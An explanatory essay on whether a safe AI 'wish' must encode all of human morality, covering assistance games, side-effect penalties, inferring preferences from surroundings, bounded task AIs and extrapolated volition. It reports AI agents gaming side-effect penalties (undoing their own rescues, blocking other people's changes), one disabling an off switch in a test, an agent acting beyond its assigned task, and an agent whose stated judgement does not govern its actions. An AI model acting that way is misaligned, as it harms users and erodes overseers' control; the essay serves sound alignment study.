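This imaginary agent is much closer to Bensinger's genie than anything in the tests of missing requirements. Better inference wouldn't help, because the agent could already produce the right judgement on request, and Barnett's function would return the right answer, but that judgement wouldn't control what the agent did. The attack still wouldn't prove that the agent had a fixed goal that it valued above people's safety, since an agent with inconsistent habits might also give one answer in conversation and do something else during a long task.

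## Must a safe wish contain the whole of human morality?

Even if developers solved that problem, so that an agent's judgement about what people want always controlled what it did, they would still need to know how much that judgement has to cover. Yudkowsky held in 2007 that it must cover an entire human morality, because no smaller wish is safe.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* argues that a safe wish has to include all of the wisher's values. He might need any of them to judge some path that leads to his wish, and he can't predict which path the genie will take.

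The claim that a safe wish must contain the whole of human morality must be about everything that has to guide the genie's choice, whether it comes from the wish or was already in the genie. The wish itself can be short, since one sentence is enough for a safe genie. "Morality" also has to include preferences that nobody would call moral. As one commenter pointed out, someone who wishes for tasty ice cream may care even more about staying slim.

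### What the argument assumes

A safe wish needs to contain the whole of human morality only if the genie searches a wide range of paths. A lift can only go up, go down or stop, so its designers don't have to specify the value of Bach's music. A chess engine is far stronger than any human player, but it searches only legal moves, so its owner can safely ask it to win without giving it any morals. Yudkowsky partly allows for this. He says it is especially hard to predict which values will matter when a wish is longer-term or wider-range than a rescue, and he sets weak genies aside. He doesn't discuss a powerful genie with a narrow range.

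The range isn't always obvious from the request, though. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) describes how the AI researcher Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. The agent found the bug, but along the way it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and set up a local web server, none of which he had asked for.

The search also has to be strong enough to pick out a rare disaster. With the 20-metre wish, the pump can't make any outcome more than about 20 times as likely as it would otherwise have been, and quantilizers have a similar limit.

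Finally, "safe" has to mean that no possible path ends in something the wisher would hate. If it only means that such paths are unlikely, he can leave things out. Suppose, using invented figures, that the son covers the 20 likeliest problems and omits 1,000 other values, each with a one-in-10-million chance of serious damage during an ordinary rescue. The chance of serious damage to any of them is then at most one in 10,000, and the 20-metre wish raises it to at most one in 500. He can work this out without knowing which value is at risk. He would probably accept those odds if the worst possible loss were a fugue, but not if it were a city. The calculation gives him no useful limit on the risk if the optimiser can make rare outcomes a million times likelier.

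One commenter thought a totally safe genie was unattainable and suggested aiming for "nearly safe" ones, such as a genie that adopts the moral code of a randomly chosen living person. With most people's codes, the genie would get the mother out alive, even if those people disagreed with her son about how many murderers' lives hers is worth.

Yudkowsky's claim is therefore much more plausible when the search is strong, its range is wide, and even a small chance of disaster is unacceptable. He was worried about an AI that fits this description. People have proposed several ways to avoid writing out a whole morality for such a machine.

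### Learning the values without sharing them

A genie doesn't have to hold the son's values to act on them. Another commenter compared such a genie to a traveller who follows local customs he doesn't believe in. The genie would study the son, work out what he would give himself if he had its powers, and give him that.

If this is possible, Yudkowsky was wrong to write that a safe genie must share the wisher's values, because one that reliably served the wisher would do just as well. The genie still needs the information, but it gets it by observation. Somebody also has to build a genie that wants to serve the son, and Yudkowsky and Barnett disagree about that part.

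A model of the son accurate enough to predict his verdict on anything may be detailed enough to count as a person. One reader asked whether people would be comfortable creating and then deleting such models, and how they could be sure they weren't models themselves.

There is also a difference between what someone would give himself and what is safe for him. When a commenter raised this, the reply was that people choose to parachute and climb mountains, so danger is not a problem if they want it. But what a person wants can change from one moment to the next. An alcoholic may throw away a bottle of wine because he knows he will want it later. A genie would have to decide whether to follow his earlier desire to be rid of the wine or his later desire to drink it.

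### Asking before acting

Jiro's proposal, that the genie describe its plan and wait for consent, needs even less. The son doesn't have to list his values or have a genie that knows them, as long as he recognises a bad plan when he hears one. Jiro compared this to the Turing test, in which a judge questions a machine to see whether it can pass for human. Both rely on people being better at asking questions as they go along than at writing a complete list in advance. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* similarly argues that jury trials depend on people judging what is reasonable in a particular case because nobody can fully specify it beforehand.

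The way the genie chooses its plans matters more than whether people can judge miracles, which Jiro's critics doubted. Suppose a million disastrous plans would score better than an ordinary rescue, and that after careful questioning the son would still wrongly approve one in 10,000 of them, or 100 plans. If the genie offers the first workable plan it thinks of, it will almost never offer one of those 100. If it looks for the highest-scoring plan that he would approve, it will probably find one of them, even if it isn't trying to deceive him.

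The genie could ask the son about the points it is unsure of, instead of having him approve complete plans. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues formalized this idea mathematically in 2016, in what researchers now call assistance games. In these games, a person and a machine share one objective, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a range of possible objectives and treats whatever the person says and does as evidence about which is right. It has a reason to ask questions because the answers may change what it should do.

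The decision to ask can be very simple. Let $p$ be the probability that the son objects to something in the plan, $L$ the loss from going ahead if he does, and $c$ the cost of asking, including any danger to his mother while the genie waits. If a harmless alternative is available and he answers truthfully, the genie should ask when

$$pL>c$$

If $L$ is 1,000 and $c$ is 5, a genie that sees a 1% chance of an objection expects to lose 10 by not asking, so it asks. At 0.1%, it expects to lose only 1, so it goes ahead without asking. If it sees no chance of an objection, it never asks, however large $L$ is.

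So a genie can ask questions instead of relying on a list of the son's values, but only if it already suspects roughly what he might care about. The coding agents that seldom asked about missing rules had the same problem.

A variant called inverse reward design treats the wish as evidence of what the wisher wants. The son was thinking of ordinary rescues, where "as far away as possible" and "alive and out of danger" rank the options in much the same way, so his wish doesn't show which of the two he meant. A genie that noticed this would be cautious about explosions, which can increase distance without increasing safety. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) points out that the method assumes the stated goal was right for the situations its designer had in mind. If the son's wish was already wrong for ordinary fires, the genie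 will trust it too much.

### Leaving everything else alone

A genie could also grant the wish while changing as little else as possible. It would then spare the dog, the fugue and the town downstream even though nobody had mentioned them.

To do this, it needs a measure of change. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which measures how many possible situations the agent has put out of reach. Let $S$ be the set of all possible states of the world, $s_t$ the present state, and $s'_t$ a baseline state for comparison, such as the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing. $R(x;s)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $s$. In the simplest version it is 1 if the agent can get there at all and 0 if it can't. The penalty is

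$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

and the agent's total reward is its reward for the task minus $\beta d$, where $\beta$ sets how cautious it is.

Imagine a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the way. The robot can be on either side of the room and the vase can be intact or broken, so there are four states. Walking around the vase takes slightly longer than going straight through it, and earns a reward of 0.9 instead of 1.

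| Route | Task reward | States still reachable | Penalty $d$ | Total with $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round the vase | 0.9 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Through the vase | 1 | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The robot walks round the vase for any $\beta$ above 0.2. It can still do damage when the task requires it. If an omelette is worth 10 and breaking the eggs also has a penalty of 0.5, the robot makes the omelette for any $\beta$ below 20, whereas an absolute ban on irreversible actions would have prevented it from doing so.

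Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with a set of extra goals. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best score the agent could still get on extra goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

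Suppose the robot has two extra goals, to put flowers in the vase and to stand by the window, each worth 1. Breaking the vase reduces the value of the first to 0 and doesn't affect the second, so the fraction is 1/2. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the researchers' default, the shortcut is worth about 0.67 and the robot again prefers to walk round.

The extra goals don't have to resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and in small grid worlds as few as five were enough to discourage side effects. This is some of the best evidence that a safe wish doesn't need to include every value. An action that ruins one goal often ruins many others, so an agent can protect things people care about without knowing what they are. The simplest version of the method failed one test, in which disabling an off switch had a delayed effect. Having the agent look several steps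 ahead is meant to fix that.

These methods depend heavily on the baseline, the state the agent compares the world with. If the baseline is the world's starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry customer could eat it. If the baseline is the world as it would be had the agent never acted, the agent may undo its own work. In another test, some agents rescued a vase from the end of a belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. A genie with this flaw could carry the son's mother out of the fire and then return her to it. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems.

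Even so, this comparison might not prevent the explosion. If the genie does nothing, the building burns down and the mother dies. If it ignites the gas, the building is destroyed and she dies a few minutes sooner. The two futures leave the genie with almost the same options, so the penalty is small. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a similar weakness with an agent driving a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would crash the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Under attainable utility preservation, a real rescue might have a larger penalty than the explosion, because the method counts gains in what the agent can achieve as well as losses. Turner and colleagues count gains so that an agent has no incentive to avoid being switched off.

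The son would therefore still have to ask for his mother to be alive. The penalty would be more useful for protecting everyone else, although it doesn't account for how much they matter. If a state records only whether a vase is intact and whether a neighbour is alive, breaking the vase and killing the neighbour each put half the states out of reach, so each has a penalty of 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight and learning the weights from people. That would help, but it would also bring back some of the information about values that the method was supposed to do without.

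*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three shortcomings of the original attainable utility method. The method requires working out the best way to pursue every extra goal, offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$ for a given safety target, and gives no formal guarantee about how often the agent will break the limits.

### Clues in the way people have left things

Rohin Shah and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a machine could infer some of the missing values from its surroundings. People have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before a machine arrives, so the state of the place is evidence of what they want.

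For example, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people care about it. Suppose that people who didn't care would break it on one crossing in ten, and that people who did care would never break it. If people didn't care, the vase would have only about a 0.5% chance of surviving 50 crossings. A robot that began with even odds and found the vase intact after those crossings should be about 99.5% sure that people care about it. Similarly, a dam that people have kept in repair for decades suggests that they don't want a flood.

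But the method assumes that people arranged what the machine sees, and nobody arranged the fire. In a revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues expected Shah's approach to make agents interfere with ordinary changes, because it treats the starting state as the one to preserve. According to Turner and colleagues, Shah's approach also assumes that the correct reward adds up separate features of the world. The son's values don't add up this way, because burns matter to him only if his mother survives.

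It also can't reveal preferences about things that people have never been able to change. The Moon, for example, would be intact whether or not anyone cared about it. A powerful genie may be able to change many such things.

### Yudkowsky's bounded genies

Yudkowsky later took an interest in genies that would need less than a whole morality, and discussed them on Arbital, a website that published explanations of AI alignment. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an advanced AI that carries out orders of limited scope, each achievable with limited effort. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a genie, as opposed to a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. Getting the mother out of the building is such a task, but maximising her distance from it isn't, because more effort always increases the distance.

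The page suggests that telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other side effects might be easier than describing everything people value. The AI could also ask questions before and during a task, provided that it recognised when a situation was ambiguous. Developers could limit its power to what the task requires. They could also give it conservative concepts, which draw a tight boundary around the examples it has seen. If it learned what a burrito is this way, anything it made as a burrito really would be one. A similarly tight concept of a rescue, based on what firemen do, would exclude explosions without anyone having to mention them.

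In the comments, Yudkowsky gave a more than 50% chance that a sovereign would be much harder to build than such a genie. He also said it was possible that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, in which case a sovereign would be only about 1% harder.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the genie would be much easier. He thought it could avoid doing harm only if it could predict what its user would call harm, and an AI that could predict this might as well predict the user's instructions too. Yudkowsky answered that the genie could avoid all unnecessary large effects, including harmless ones, and tell the user about any it expected to cause. The user would have to put up with some pointless caution and questions, but the genie could make a burrito without knowing what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making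 on society.

Christiano's alternative was an AI that consults people occasionally and otherwise acts on its prediction of what they would say. He expected most wrong predictions to be harmless, since an AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of human values to predict that people won't order their own deaths. Yudkowsky worried about remarks that are rare but essential. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of asking "Wait, is anyone upstairs?" in each round of instructions. Over 100 independent rounds, a real user would have about a 63% chance of asking it at least once. An AI that always predicts the most likely response would never predict the question, even though each of its predictions was reasonable.

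The reader who thought in 2024 that the wishes essay had aged badly cited Arbital as a sign that Yudkowsky may have abandoned its strongest statements. That is partly right. In 2007 he wrote that the only safe genie is one that shares all your criteria, whereas the Arbital page treats a powerful genie that doesn't share them all as a serious possibility, provided the genie is restricted. The page gives no reason to think that a short wish would be safe with an unrestricted genie, and it says that restricting the genie might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

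The bounded genie also leaves more to its user, who has to choose the tasks. According to the page, this power will keep tempting people for as long as they use the genie. Because the genie doesn't need a whole morality to carry out orders, it can't be relied on to refuse wicked ones.

### When all your values aren't enough

A commenter on the 2007 essay had the opposite worry, that a genie with all the wisher's criteria might still be unsafe. Those criteria developed while people had a fairly small range of options, and they may work only within that range.

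The commenter compared this to overfitting. A curve with five adjustable numbers can pass through any five data points and still be far off on the sixth, whereas a simple line that fits all five fairly well will often predict the sixth better. Food is a more familiar example. When people could choose only among the foods their surroundings provided, the tastier ones were often healthier. Manufacturers now search a much larger range of foods and find some that taste very good but aren't healthy at all. Similarly, the feeling that we should grab something before it runs out was a good guide until shops began exploiting it with limited-time offers.

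A genie would search a far larger range of outcomes than any manufacturer. In every rescue the son has heard of, a woman who comes out unhurt, recognises him and thanks him is his mother. The genie might be able to produce a copy who does all of this while the original burns. If the son has never had to decide whether a copy counts as his mother, the copy may meet his criteria, because his experience gave him no reason to distinguish the two.

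Another reader asked how a lost quality could be valuable if people's criteria, including their unconscious ones, don't value it. The commenter wasn't sure and accepted that the worry might be confused. But suppose several alien species told us that we had slightly misunderstood goodness and that we would correct our views in a few thousand years. We might then see our present criteria as an approximation, much as Galileo's methods agree with modern physics about the cases he studied but not about everything else.

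A similar comment compared writing down human morality for an AI to perfecting Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The reply was "You're right. Hence, CEV." CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky had proposed in 2004. An AI would work from what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, rather than from their present values. It would act only where those extrapolated wishes agreed.

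This addresses part of the worry. A better-informed son would know that the genie could make copies, and he could decide what he thought of them before it chose a rescue. He would also have a chance to notice if the new options lacked something he cared about. This also means that even a wish that contained all of his present morality would not be enough.

But extrapolation also leads outside the usual range. Nobody has met a person who has thought for a thousand years with perfect information, so the son has little basis for deciding whether to trust one. The result may also depend on which arguments that person hears first. The AI could limit itself to extrapolating a short way, or to acting on conclusions that many different versions of the son would reach, but it might then have very little to act on.

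A bounded genie avoids much of this difficulty by considering only options that people already know how to judge. If it is limited to the kinds of rescue that firemen have carried out before, the son's ordinary criteria should work well, but it can't save his mother when no rescue of that kind is possible.
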